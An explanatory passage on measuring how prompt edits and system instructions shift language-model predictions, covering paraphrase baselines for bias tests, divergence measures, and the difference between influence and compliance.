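Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that any measured effect needs a baseline. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence. The difference between these rates is well within chance, so the 14.9% alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

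The baseline has to involve an edit of similar size to the one being tested. In one study of medical cases, rewording 5% of the tokens changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer to one of the questions in 6% of cases, and rewording 60% changed it in 14%. The main experiments therefore used a model to paraphrase each prompt, changing about the same share of tokens as the edit under test. A second baseline added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment. This is closer to a system prompt, which also adds text instead of replacing it.

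Yang and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influence medical advice from language models. That study used 100 cases and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should see a doctor. They tested four kinds of edit on two Llama models, with five measures for each question, or 120 tests in all. Only five showed an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. All five were for expressive language ("really", exclamation marks) in the smaller model, and none were for gender edits.

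Repeated sampling from the same prompt wasn't a sufficient control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than the random variation between samples, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

A test that almost never finds an effect could be too strict, so they checked it on the question "Is this patient male?", where gender must matter. After the gender edit, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. They also made the patient a year older, which shouldn't affect the answer about gender. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect, while the fifth, KL divergence, just crossed the usual significance threshold.

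The method also detected a small effect that would be hard to see from the answers alone. Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely altered the answer, because the log odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies. The gender edit changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

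In simulations with known effects, the KL and JS divergences detected moderate effects far more often than counts of changed answers did. But a divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a prediction moved towards "professor" or "nurse". Yang and colleagues used a regression on the log odds to measure the direction.

A negative result in these tests doesn't prove that an effect is absent. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes it harder to show that the tested edit has a larger effect than paraphrasing. In another set of high-stakes decisions, changing the demographic details moved the log odds by up to 1.0, but none of the 14 comparisons differed significantly from paraphrasing, so any real effect couldn't be distinguished from the model's general sensitivity to wording.

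The method also compares probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Yang and colleagues caution that next-token probabilities aren't meaningful in this way for open-ended text. For a long response, a researcher could apply the same idea by comparing the sum of the shifts for the instruction under study with the sum for an irrelevant instruction of the same length.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a control of this kind to a fixed text in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same message in a conversation as the model's own, as the user's or as a system message, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions. For comparison, they changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the message. In models that could recognise their own messages, changing the word typically had 8% of the effect of switching the message from the user to the model.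 In models with no sign of such recognition, it had 81%. The raw divergence alone would not show that relabelling a message can affect one model far more than a one-word change does, and another only slightly more.

### Influence is not compliance

Three invented instructions show how much the two can differ. Each probability is for the word in the second column, at the point where it could appear.

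| Instruction | Word | Without → with | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in English" (to a question in English) | Any English word | 0.99 → 0.999 | 0.01 |
| "Answer in French" (to a question in English) | Any French word | 0.0001 → 0.10 | 6.9 |
| "Don't mention the price" | "price" | 0.001 → 0.01 | 2.3 |

The model would have answered in English anyway, so the first instruction has almost no influence even though the model follows it nearly every time. The shift for a word v can't exceed −log p(v | reference), which is about 0.01 when the word's reference probability is 0.99. A small shift can therefore mean either that the model ignored the instruction or that it never needed it, and reading the response usually shows which.

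The second instruction makes a French opening a thousand times as likely, but the model still answers in English nine times out of ten. In the third case, mentioning the price in the instruction makes the model more likely to mention it, so the forbidden word raises the total for a response that breaks the rule. Using this total to score obedience would reward the violation.

A shift is thus evidence about what caused a response, while compliance depends on what the response contains. A developer deciding whether to keep a system prompt needs to measure both. If the responses comply and the divergence over many of them is close to zero, the prompt is probably unnecessary for those questions. If the divergence is large and the responses don't comply, the prompt is affecting the responses, but not in the way the developer intended.

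### The reference and the text already written

Any statement about influence also depends on the reference context. For a fixed response, the sums are related in a simple way:

shift(prompt against nothing) = shift(prompt against default) + shift(default against nothing)

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −40 with a custom system prompt, −42 with a default one and −55 with none. The response is about seven times as likely with the custom prompt as with the default one, and more than three million times as likely as with no prompt. Most of the larger increase comes from having any assistant prompt at all. Both figures are correct, but only the first is relevant to a developer choosing between the two prompts.

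The text already written affects how the total is divided among the tokens. Suppose a model follows the instruction to answer in French and writes 100 tokens. The instruction might raise the probability of the first French word from 0.0001 to 0.95, a shift of 9.2 nats. After that, both runs are continuing a French text, so the remaining shifts could all be close to zero. The average would be about 0.09 nats per token, and a chart of the shifts would show a large effect on only one word, although the instruction determined the language of the whole answer.

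The same thing happens across a conversation. If the model's earlier replies are in French and both runs include them, even the first word of a new reply may have a shift near zero. Keeping those replies in both runs measures only the effect the instruction still has. A researcher who wants to measure its effect since the start would have to generate the conversation again without the instruction.
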